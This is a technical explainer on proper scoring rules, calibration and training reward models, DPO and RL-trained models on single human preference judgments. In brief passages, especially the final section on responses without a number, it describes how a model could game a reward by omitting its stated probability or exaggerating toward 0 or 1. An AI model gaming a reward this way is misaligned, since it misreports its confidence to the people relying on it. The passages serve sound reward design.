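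pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4p for q = 0.7.

Choosing B 70% of the time earns 0.58, and always choosing B earns 0.70. Training on this reward therefore pushes p to 1, and would do the same if 51% or 99% of people preferred B.

Absolute error, |p − Y|, has the same flaw as the matching reward, despite its similarity to the Brier score. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is 1 minus the expected matching reward, so it is also best at p = 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the best report under absolute error is 0 or 1 unless q = 0.5, in which case all reports do equally well.

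They also give a quick test for any proposed score. Let L₁(p) and L₀(p) be the losses when the judgment is 1 and 0. If the expected loss has its minimum at p = q, its slope there must be zero, which requires

L₀′(p) / L₁′(p) = −p / (1 − p).

The Brier score and the log loss both satisfy this. For absolute error, the ratio is −1 at every p.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between reports on the same side of 0.5. Suppose a report earns one point whenever the answer it gives the higher probability matches the judgment. For q = 0.7, every report above 0.5 then has an expected score of 0.7. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classifies this score as proper, because no report does better than the honest one, but not strictly proper, because others, such as 0.51 and 0.99, do equally well. The hinge loss, which is used to train support vector machines,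 is not proper. According to *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012), it puts the prediction on the correct side of the decision boundary but doesn't yield a meaningful probability.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to exaggerate or otherwise misstate their beliefs. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who cannot tell the days apart does best by announcing 30% every day, which scores 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so these figures are twice what they would be under this report's definition.

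Gneiting and Raftery trace the log score, and the general idea of a proper score, to Good's 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*. The word "proper" apparently came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

### What all proper scores have in common

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and a graph of expected loss against the rate q shows where they come from. The noise floor is a curve on this graph. For the Brier score, it is the arch q(1 − q), which rises from 0 at either end to 0.25 in the middle. The expected loss of a fixed report p is a straight line, because q only sets the weights on two fixed losses. This line touches the noise floor at q = p and, if the score is strictly proper, lies above it everywhere else.

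For a report of 0.9, the line touches the arch at a height of 0.09 and has a slope of −0.8. At q = 0.7, which is 0.2 to the left, its height is 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.25, as in the table.

The construction also works in reverse. Any smooth, strictly concave arch gives a strictly proper score if we use its tangents as the expected losses. McCarthy stated a version of this result in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous and more general form in 2007.

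The shape of the arch determines which mistakes are penalized most, and we can describe that shape in terms of decisions. Suppose someone acts whenever p exceeds a threshold t, with a loss of t for acting needlessly and 1 − t for failing to act when necessary. The earlier umbrella example is the case t = 0.25, with both losses multiplied by 4.

Averaging the cost over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with equal weight on each, gives half the Brier score. If the judgment is 0, the person acts needlessly at every threshold below p, and the average cost is p²/2. If it is 1, the person fails to act at every threshold above p, and the average cost is (1 − p)²/2. Weighting each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)) instead gives the log loss. Gneiting and Raftery credit Schervish (1989) with the general form of this result.

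The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log loss gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. A choice between two versions of a chatbot's answer usually depends on thresholds near 0.5, but a decision about a rare but serious side effect may depend on whether its probability is 0.1% or 1%.

### Brier score or log loss

The Brier score and log loss differ most for probabilities near 0 and 1. If an event has a rate of 1% and a model reports 0.1%, the tenfold error raises the expected Brier score by 0.00008, less than 1% of its noise floor, but raises the expected log loss by 0.014, or 25% of its floor. A developer who compares models of rare events by their Brier scores could easily miss such an error.

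The scores also produce different training signals. A network usually computes a raw score s and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), whose derivative is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to s are

log loss: p − Y,

Brier score: 2(p − Y)p(1 − p).

The additional factor p(1 − p) in the Brier gradient almost vanishes when the model is nearly certain. The table shows what happens when the judgment is 0:

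| Report p | Log loss | Gradient of log loss | Brier score | Gradient of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.162 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

With the Brier score, the correction for a wrong answer is largest when the model reports 2/3 and shrinks as the report rises further, so a confidently wrong model learns very slowly from its mistakes. If it reports 0.999 on items with a rate of 0.7, the average gradient is 0.299 for the log loss and 0.0006 for the Brier score. The average Brier score is still best at a report of 0.7, but gradient descent may take a very long time to get there.

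Log loss has its own problem when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. Menon and colleagues explain that logistic regression struggles there because the raw score must go to infinity. They mention that some statisticians have proposed ordinary linear regression as a more robust alternative for rare events.

A small gradient is sometimes an advantage. Suppose people accidentally click the wrong button on 1% of items, and consider items on which everyone prefers B. B is then recorded 99% of the time, so 0.99 is the best report under any proper score, including these two, and no proper score can undo the errors. But when a model reports 0.999 and the recorded judgment is 0, the gradient for that item is 500 times as large under the log loss as under the other score. Because the model adjusts parameters that also affect other items, a few wrong clicks can do more damage under the log loss.

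When a confident prediction is followed by the opposite judgment, neither score can show whether the model was wrong or the annotator misclicked. The log loss is a better choice if model errors are more likely, and the Brier score is better if misclicks are more likely.

Clipping is a common way to limit the log loss. With a limit of 0.01, the calculation replaces any report above 0.99 with 0.99 and any below 0.01 with 0.01, so no judgment costs more than 4.61. This creates three problems:

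- The score is no longer strictly proper near the ends. If the true rate is 0.995, all reports from 0.99 to 1 have the same expected loss.
- If the clipping is part of the training loss, the gradient is zero beyond the limit. A model that wrongly reports 0.999 gets no correction at all, which is worse than the small correction from the Brier score.
- Average losses depend on the limit. If a model is certain and wrong on 1% of items, those items add 0.046 to its average loss with a limit of 0.01, and 0.345 with a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Two published log losses may not be comparable if their authors clipped differently.

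For a network with a sigmoid output, I expect log loss to be the better starting point, unless wrong labels are a serious concern.

A mixture also works, because the sum of two strictly proper scores is strictly proper. Cheng and colleagues train on one. The gradient argument doesn't apply to models that write their probabilities as text, where the bounded range of the Brier score matters more. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Brier score, unlike the log loss, can be safely added to a reward for correct answers.

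### When the model cannot represent the rates

If a model can produce the correct rate for every item, all strictly proper scores have the same optimum. They also have the same optimum if the model must assign one probability to every item in a group, since the best probability is then the group's average rate. The optimum can differ between scores when the form of the model makes its probabilities for different items depend on each other.

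Suppose there are 100 rare items, each with a rate of 0.01, for every even item, which has a rate of 0.5. The model must report exactly ten times as much on even items as on rare ones. It can't be right about both:

| | Report on rare items | Report on even items |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Best fit by Brier score | 0.030 | 0.30 |
| Best fit by log loss | 0.014 | 0.14 |

Minimizing the log loss keeps the reported probabilities for rare items close to the truth but makes those for even items less accurate. Minimizing the Brier score leaves a threefold overestimate on rare items, because an error of only 0.02 on each adds little to the score.

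Fitting a model with a proper score generally means minimising that score's divergence between the data and the model, as *The geometry of proper scoring rules* describes. This divergence is the average of (p − q)² for the Brier score and the average of KL(q‖p) for the log loss. Menon and colleagues note that a sufficiently flexible model avoids the conflict. A large language model may be flexible enough in principle, but a small network on top of fixed features often isn't. In that case, the choice of score should depend on the decisions that will use the reported probabilities.

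### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score can be poor because the reports are miscalibrated or because they don't separate items with high rates from items with low ones. The meteorologist Murphy distinguished these causes in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the items by their report. Let p_k be the report in group k, f_k the fraction of 1s in that group, and f the fraction of 1s overall. Then

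Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where, averaging over items,

- reliability is the average of (p_k − f_k)², which is zero for calibrated reports, so lower is better despite the name;
- resolution is the average of (f_k − f)², which is larger when the groups have very different rates;
- uncertainty is f(1 − f), the score of a constant report equal to the overall rate.

The three forecasters from the earlier example, with 50 lopsided questions (q = 0.9) and 50 divisive ones (q = 0.5), have these expected scores:

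| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the overall average | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| Knows each rate | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.509 |
| Confuses the two kinds of question | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.949 |

The confused forecaster has the worst score but the same resolution as the one who knows each rate. Anyone who notices the pattern can make the reports perfect by replacing each 0.5 with 0.9 and each 0.9 with 0.5. This kind of relabelling can't help the constant forecaster, who gives every question the same report. Zhu and Ebert point out more generally that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but can't improve resolution.

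Brier's paper describes a real series of 85 forecasts in which rain followed only half of those that gave it a probability of 80% or more. Rain was still more frequent after higher forecasts, so Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

The uncertainty term is the noise floor plus the variance of the rates, by the variance split from the X-ray example. Here that is 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21. The constant forecaster captures none of the variance of the rates. We can measure from single judgments how much of this variance a model has captured, but not how much remains.

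In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the split with almost no algebra by calculating the Brier scores of the original reports, the recalibrated reports (each p_k replaced by f_k) and the constant report f. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score, resolution is the constant score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the constant score. For the confused forecaster, reliability is 0.33 − 0.17 = 0.16, resolution is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04, and uncertainty is 0.21.

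The same subtraction works for the log loss, where the confused forecaster has a reliability of 0.439, a resolution of 0.102 and an uncertainty of 0.611. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits this way, with its own noise-floor function in place of q(1 − q) and its own divergence in place of (p − q)².

The formulas assume that many items share each report. A network's reports usually all differ, so with one judgment per item, every f_k is 0 or 1. The reliability term then equals the entire Brier score and the resolution equals the uncertainty, even if the model reports every rate correctly. Sorting similar reports into bins avoids this, but as Siegert explains, the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because the reports within a bin still differ.

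## Training a model directly on single judgments

Direct training adjusts a model by gradient descent on a proper scoring rule. It requires a numerical output, which a language model can supply through a small added layer that turns its internal features into one number. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a raw score s for the item and convert it to a report p with the sigmoid function. The raw score, or logit, is the log-odds of the report, log(p/(1 − p)).
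2. Compute the log loss or Brier score of the report against the recorded 0 or 1, and adjust the parameters to lower the average.
3. At intervals, compute the same loss on judgments that the model never trains on, and keep the version with the lowest value.
4. Fit a simple correction to the reports on further held-out judgments.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, use this procedure for a model that answers questions about court documents, such as whether the court granted an injunction. They train on the sum of the log loss and Brier score, stop early, restore the best weights and then fit the correction. They prefer this to reinforcement learning when the label is known, because it reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. Most of their questions have one right answer, but the steps are the same when people disagree.

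### Why the label should be a sampled vote

When an item has several votes, one randomly chosen vote is a better training label than the majority verdict. Developers often train on the majority verdict, but it doesn't show how large the majority is.

*Training a classifier with a probabilistic data set* (Carpenter, 2023) measured the difference by simulation. In each of 32 runs, Carpenter drew 32 random coefficients and 1,024 items with correlated features, and used a logistic model with those coefficients to set each item's true rate. Carpenter then fitted logistic regressions to several kinds of label, with a penalty on large coefficients, and summed the squared errors of the 32 coefficient estimates. Estimating every coefficient as zero would give an expected sum of 32.

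| Training label | Mean error of the coefficients | Mean log loss on new judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 11.9 | 0.30 |
| One sampled judgment | 5.0 | 0.26 |
| True rate, as a weight on both outcomes | 2.6 | 0.25 |
| Log-odds of the true rate, by linear regression | 1.2 | 0.25 |

Bayesian fits gave the same ranking. The published code sets two of the 32 features to a constant 1, so no method can estimate their coefficients separately. This adds about 1 to every error in the middle column but doesn't change the ranking.

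Majority verdicts do badly because they contain no information about the size of the coefficients. Doubling all the true coefficients would leave every verdict the same. In Carpenter's simulation, only the penalty kept the fitted coefficients from growing without limit.

Training on the true rate does better than training on a sampled vote because weighting both outcomes by q gives the expected log loss, while a sampled vote gives a noisy estimate of it. In practice nobody has the true rates, but a developer with ten votes on an item can use the fraction of 1s as the weight. The differences in log loss are small partly because most simulated items had rates far from 0.5. A loss of 0.25 corresponds to a rate of about 0.93.

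### When a model memorises the votes

Suppose ten near-identical items each have a 0.7 probability of receiving a vote for B. Each gets one vote, and seven of the ten votes are for B. A model that pools the items predicts 0.7 for each. A model that can tell them apart may instead memorise the votes, predicting 1 for seven items and 0 for three, with zero training loss. But a fresh vote on one of these items matches the memorised vote with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the expected Brier score on fresh votes is 0.42, twice the attainable minimum of 0.21.

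| Report where the vote was 1 | Report where it was 0 | Training Brier score | Brier score on fresh votes | Log loss on fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | infinite |

When the reported probability of B is 0.7, the gradient of the log loss pushes the raw score up by 0.3 for each of the seven votes for B and down by 0.7 for each of the other three. These pushes cancel in any parameter that affects all ten items equally, but not in one that affects only a single item, perhaps through an unusual phrase in its text. Training keeps moving that parameter until the report for that item matches its vote.

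Noisy labels alone do not prevent learning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 300,000 simulated preference labels, each drawn once and then held fixed. Of these, 33.6% differed from the noiseless label. The results still followed the scaling trend from the noiseless experiment, though less tightly. The researchers suggest that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

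### Limiting memorisation

The simplest remedy is to train for only a few epochs (passes through the data). During the first epoch, every vote is new to the model, so each update moves it, on average, towards a lower loss on new votes. From the second epoch on, the model can also lower its training loss by recalling votes it has already seen.

Most of the evidence comes from reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score a chatbot's output. *Command A* (2025) reports that the reward models for the Command A language model memorised heavily and collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. Its developers switched to one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples, followed by a second stage on about 350,000 better ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes one epoch as common practice but cites several recent projects with strong results from two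 or more.

These reports may not conflict. Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, meaning how often they rank the better answer first, and overconfidence doesn't lower accuracy. A developer who needs probabilities should instead use held-out log loss or Brier score to decide when to stop training.

Weight decay penalises large parameters, which discourages a model from memorising an item through a parameter of its own. Suppose each of the ten items has a raw score equal to a shared number plus an item-specific number w, and we add w²/2 to the log loss for each item. The reports that minimise the total loss are then 0.75 for the items with a vote of 1 and 0.57 for the others, and their Brier score on fresh votes is 0.22. With a tenth of that penalty, the reports are 0.90 and 0.24, and the Brier score is 0.30. The right strength depends on the data, so developers choose it by held-out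 loss as well.

Ensembling averages the predictions of several models. Suppose each model gives a new item the vote of the most similar item in its training data. On items with a rate of 0.7, a single model has an expected Brier score of 0.42. If K models copy independent votes, their average prediction has an expected score of 0.21 × (1 + 1/K), or 0.23 for ten models. This works only if the models were trained on different votes, because models that have memorised the same vote on the same item will all repeat it.

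Reward models vary a lot from one training run to the next. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compares ten independently trained models and finds that the median variance of their scores for the same answer exceeds 3.81 on every dataset, a standard deviation of almost 2. A change of 2 in a raw score moves a reported probability from 0.5 to 0.88. Some of the variation could be a constant offset between models, which cancels when we compare two answers, but offsets did not explain all of it in this study.

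The evidence that ensembles give better probabilities is weaker. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares two kinds of ensemble with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian final layer as ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Models trained on about 62,000 preference pairs had similar calibration under all four methods, with an ECE below 0.1. No method was consistently best on a score that combined accuracy and confidence. Model size and the starting model mattered most. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better if it had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The 62,000 labels came from an AI system, so the result may not apply to single human votes.

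### What recalibration can repair

Even a well-stopped model may be too confident. Recalibration leaves the model alone and applies a function to its reports, fitted by a proper scoring rule on held-out judgments. There are three common choices:

- Temperature scaling, as before, divides the raw score s by one fitted positive number, T.
- Platt scaling replaces s with as + b, where a and b are fitted.
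- Isotonic regression fits any function that never decreases as the report rises.

| Fault | True rates | Reports | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too extreme | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.9 | Repairs it (T = 2.6) | Repairs it | Repairs it |
| Shifted upwards | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.9 | No, because 0.5 stays at 0.5 | Repairs it | Repairs it |
| Unevenly distorted | 0.45, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | No | No | Repairs it |
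| Wrong order | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9 | No | Only if a can be negative | No |
| Different rates, same report | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 | No | No | No |

Isotonic regression sorts the held-out items by report and starts with their judgments. Whenever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never decrease. For example, judgments of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Menon and colleagues proved that a calibrated model that ranks items perfectly by their true rates must also have the right rates, so isotonic regression can recover the rates from a perfect ranking, given enough data. They also warn about the ends of the scale. If the held-out item with the highest report has a judgment of 1, every new item with a higher report gets a probability of exactly 1. Temperature and Platt scaling are safer with few held-out judgments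 because they fit only one or two numbers.

As with the earlier forecaster who always reports 0.7, no function of the report can separate the items in the last row of the table. This also limits how much recalibration can improve a model that has memorised its data. Suppose half of all items have a rate of 0.7 and half have 0.3, and the model again copies the vote of the most similar training item. Of the new items for which it reports 1, 70% have a rate of 0.7 and 30% have a rate of 0.3. Their average rate is 0.58, which is the best recalibrated report. Recalibration removes the false confidence, which improves the Brier score from 0.42 to 0.244, but it doesn't restore the lost distinction between the two kinds of item. A constant report of 0.5 scores 0.25, and a model that knows the rates scores 0.21.

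*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows a similar limit in predicting how strongly people prefer one answer over another. The paper compares two approaches, fitting thresholds to the frozen scores of ordinary reward models and learning the thresholds and scores together. Joint training predicted the strength within one level for 72.5% of 448 test examples, while the best model with frozen scores did so for fewer than half.

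The correction needs held-out judgments because a model that has memorised its training votes predicts all of them correctly. Fitting the temperature on those votes would push it toward zero, which makes every report more extreme. Antunes and colleagues note that this can also happen on a held-out set if every prediction in it is correct, so they set a lower limit on the temperature.

### Fitting an AI judge's votes to human labels

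Developers who use a language model as a judge often ask it the same question several times and take the majority answer. This treats a 5–4 vote the same as a 9–0 vote. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) instead learn from human labels how much weight to give the vote counts.

For each pair of answers, they count the judge's votes for the first answer, for the second and for a tie, and compute

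m = ½ log((votes for the first + 1) / (votes for the second + 1)).

Without ties, m is 0.09 for a 5–4 vote and 1.15 for a 9–0 vote. A second number measures how common ties are. A model with three parameters, fitted using a proper scoring rule for ordered outcomes, converts m and this second number into probabilities for the three outcomes.

With 12 votes per pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched the correct label on 56.6% of pairs in a test of factual accuracy, compared with 42.4% for majority voting. Much of the gain came from ties, which were the correct label for 53% of these pairs but the majority-vote result for only about 6%. On Chinese-to-English translations, majority voting produced too many ties, about 49% of pairs when the true figure was 18%. The method reduced this to 33%.

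The fit needs little data. Its error fell sharply over the first 60 to 80 labelled pairs and barely changed beyond 100. But parameters fitted on English-to-German translations typically made results worse on Chinese-to-English ones, so they don't always transfer.

For the translation tasks, the human label was the majority of six ratings, so the fitted probabilities describe the probability of that majority label, not the rate at which people choose each answer. Because the scoring rule is proper, a developer could estimate that rate by fitting the same model to one sampled human vote per pair. With 12 votes, the AI judge agreed with the majority of the other raters more often than seven of eight human raters did. This is easier than it sounds because one person's rating is a noisy draw.

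### Bradley–Terry reward models

The usual reward model is a special case of direct training. It gives each answer its own score r, and in the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The raw score in step 1 is thus the difference between two scores, and training minimises the log loss on the recorded choices.

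The formula assumes that each answer has one score and that these scores determine every preference rate. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the score gaps are 0.85 each, so the gap between A and C must be 1.69 and 84% must prefer A to C. If 70% actually prefer A to C, no set of scores fits all three rates. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C.

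A Bradley–Terry model fits poorly when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. By symmetry, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and so assigns a probability of 0.5 to each preference. Its expected log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that could assign 2/3 to the majority preference in every pair.

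Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that the Bradley–Terry formula holds if and only if the log-odds around every triangle of answers add up to zero. In the cycle, each of the three log-odds is log 2, so they add up to 2.08. A larger network can learn better scores but can't remove this error, because the log-odds computed from any set of scores add up to zero around a triangle.

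What the model learns instead depends on which pairs people compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that training finds the Bradley–Terry rates with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ones, weighted by how often each pair appears. If almost all comparisons in the cycle are between A and B, and the few others are split evenly between the remaining two pairs, the model gets the A–B rate right. But it gives 0.41 for B over C and for C over A, where the true rate is 0.67, so it ranks the wrong item higher in both pairs.

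Pukdee and colleagues also found that the rates always fit the formula if the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources, such as a good generator and a bad one. For other data, a developer can have a network read both answers together and output the raw score, constrained only so that swapping the answers reverses its sign. Such a network can represent a cycle, but it doesn't give each answer a single score for ranking.

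Rarely compared answers cause a further problem. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. The best fit puts whichever answer wins that single comparison infinitely far ahead of the other. The third answer has a 0.27 probability of winning it, despite its lower true score.

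Their remedy is to move the labels towards the model's own predictions after each epoch. Predictions for pairs with many comparisons still converge to those pairs' preference rates, while a pair seen once has little influence. The Command A developers use a fixed label of 0.999 for their most trusted choices, which limits the best-fitting gap between the two scores to 6.9. The scores stay finite, but the model would still be far too confident about a pair on which 20% of people disagree.

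### Preference optimisation with one label per pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula with the score

r(y) = τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model generates answer y, π_ref(y) is the same probability before training, and a larger τ is meant to keep the model closer to its starting point.

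Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this restraint fails when each pair has one label. Suppose 80% of people prefer y to y′, the two answers start out equally likely, and τ = 1. With many votes, DPO makes y four times as likely as y′. With a single vote for y, the observed preference rate is 1, and the loss keeps falling as y becomes more likely relative to y′, so the optimum gives y′ a probability of zero, whatever the value of τ. There is a 20% chance that the single vote favors y′ instead, in which case the optimum gives y a probability of zero even though most people prefer it.

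Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model is less vulnerable in practice because regularisation keeps its scores finite. A real DPO run also stops before it reaches the optimum, and a network that pools similar pairs does not fit each one separately. The argument describes the optimum that training moves towards, and how close training gets depends on the remedies described earlier.

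Their alternative, IPO, gives the model a finite target. Let h be the logarithm of how much training has changed the winner's odds against the loser. IPO minimises

(h − 1/(2τ))².

In the example, one vote for y now moves its probability, relative to y′, from 0.5 to 0.62, and many votes split at the true rate would move it to 0.57. IPO thus limits how far a single vote moves the model, but it does not recover the true rate from that vote. For an isolated pair, h corresponds to a rate of ½ + τh, which is still 1 after one vote for y. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems with a few possible answers.

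Later work applied similar limits to reward models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution, so the optimal probability is never exactly 0 or 1. As with weight decay, the strength of the penalty affects the reported probabilities, so they still need checking against held-out votes.

A DPO-trained model's estimate of how many people prefer each of two answers comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scores defined above, not from the probabilities with which the model generates them. Wills and colleagues point out that one answer can have the higher score while the model remains more likely to generate the other, and that both answers can become less likely during training even as the ratio of their probabilities moves in the preferred direction.

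## Training with rewards when the model writes its probability

A language model can also write its probability as text. It reads the question and the two answers, reasons about them in words, and ends with a number such as 70%. The reasoning can improve the model's calibration. Damani and colleagues trained a model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence in an answer. Its ECE on the training task was 0.03, compared with 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

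Direct training doesn't work here because it needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a distribution it computes. A tiny change in the parameters makes some tokens slightly more likely, but it doesn't turn a written 70% into 70.01%.

Reinforcement learning instead adjusts how likely the model is to write each text. Let π(o) be the probability that the model writes the response o, and R(o) the reward for that response. The gradient of π(o) equals π(o) times the gradient of log π(o), so the gradient of the expected reward is

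∇ Σ π(o) R(o) = E[R(o) ∇ log π(o)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The right-hand side is an average over responses that the model itself writes, so we can estimate it from a few samples. We have to calculate the reward for each response, but we never need its derivative. Researchers call this estimate REINFORCE. It is noisy because it depends on which responses the model happens to write.

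Direct training avoids that noise if the model outputs its probability as a number. Antunes and colleagues make an exception for cases where we learn only the outcome of the action taken. If a court document is sent to the wrong department, we find out that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right. Yes-or-no judgments don't have this problem, since ruling out one answer leaves only the other.

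### A reward that follows the Brier score

With the right reward, reinforcement learning makes the same update on average as direct training. Suppose a model gives option a the probability p(a), and we sample one option from these probabilities. Let c(a) be 1 if the recorded judgment is for option a and 0 otherwise. The reward is c(a) − p(a), the sampled option's correctness minus the probability that the model gave it. The average update is then

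E[(c(a) − p(a)) ∇ log p(a)]

= Σ p(a) (c(a) − p(a)) ∇ log p(a)

= Σ (c(a) − p(a)) ∇ p(a)

= −½ ∇ Σ (p(a) − c(a))².

The last sum is the Brier score as Brier first defined it, summed over all options, so the reward follows half of its gradient. For a yes-or-no judgment, the sum is 2(p − Y)², and half of that is (p − Y)², the form used here.

Suppose a model reports 0.9 when the judgment is 0. With probability 0.9 we sample option 1, the reward is −0.9, and the update to the raw score is −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09. With probability 0.1 we sample option 0, the reward is 0.9, and the update is 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81. The average update is −0.162, the same update that training directly on the Brier score makes every time. With one sample per step, on average nine in ten updates are too small and the other one is five times too large.

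We must subtract p(a) because a reward of c(a) alone is the matching reward from earlier, which pushes the report to 0 or 1. The update must also treat the reward as a fixed number. If we differentiated the p(a) inside the reward too, the best report for a rate of 0.7 would be 0.6.

Cheng and colleagues reach the same goal without putting the stated probability into the reward. They draw 32 options per question, reward each draw for matching the judgment, and penalise it for matching the other draws. A confident model draws the same option almost every time, so it receives a large penalty.

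Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, compared the two kinds of training on a model that outputs a probability for each listed option without writing any text. Both versions started with the same 200 steps of direct training. One then continued with direct training, while the other switched to the reward above, with 32 sampled options per item. The results are averages over three pairs of runs, on about 10,000 test questions:

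| | Direct training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| Unanswerable questions that got a confident answer | 17.5% | 21.6% |

Reward training and direct training had the same accuracy within the margin of error. Reward training had a lower ECE in all three pairs, but was worse at recognising questions whose key evidence was missing. The lower ECE may come from the choice of score rather than from sampling, because the direct version minimised the sum of the log loss and the Brier score, while the reward follows the Brier score alone. When Gan and colleagues removed the Brier score from the direct loss, the ECE rose to 0.104, so the choice of score affects calibration by itself. Direct training on the Brier score alone would be a fairer comparison.

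### One training step

When the model writes its number after reasoning, we reward the written number with a proper score. One step for one item goes like this:

1. Sample several responses to the item from the current model.
2. Extract the number from each response.
3. Score every number against the item's single recorded judgment, for example with the reward −(p − Y)².
4. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward. The difference is the response's advantage.
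5. Change the parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose an item has a rate of 0.7 and the model writes four responses, with reports of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. Their advantages depend on which judgment the dataset holds:

| Report | Advantage if the judgment is 1 | Advantage if the judgment is 0 | Average at q = 0.7 |
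|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.14 | +0.26 | −0.02 |
| 0.7 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.02 |

With a judgment of 1, the step mainly reinforces the report of 0.9, which is wrong. As in direct training, only the average update over many similar items is in the right direction. Sampling more responses per item reduces the noise from the model's own sampling but not the noise from the judgment, because all the responses for an item are scored against the same judgment.

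The advantage applies to every token in the response, including the reasoning. Training therefore makes an argument more common if it tends to precede reported probabilities that score well. It also reinforces a useless argument that preceded a good score by chance, until training on other items corrects this.

Subtracting the mean in step 4 reduces the noise without changing the direction of the average update, because the average of ∇ log π(o) is zero. The mean of a group of G responses includes the response being scored, so subtracting it multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) avoids this shrinkage by subtracting the mean of the other responses. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction.

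Li and colleagues use a reward of this kind to train AI judges on single votes.

### Responses without a usable number

Some responses contain no number, or one outside the allowed range. The training code still has to give them a reward, and a poor choice can ruin the training. Brier rewards are never positive, and an honest report of 0.7 earns −0.21 on average, so if a response with no number earned 0, the best policy would be never to write one.

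Even −0.25, the reward for reporting 0.5, can be too high for an answer that leaves out the probability. A model that reports the true rate earns at least −0.25 on average, but one that still reports 0.9 on items with a rate of 0.5 averages −0.41, so it could gain by leaving out the number instead of correcting it. Giving such answers −1, the worst possible Brier reward, removes that incentive.

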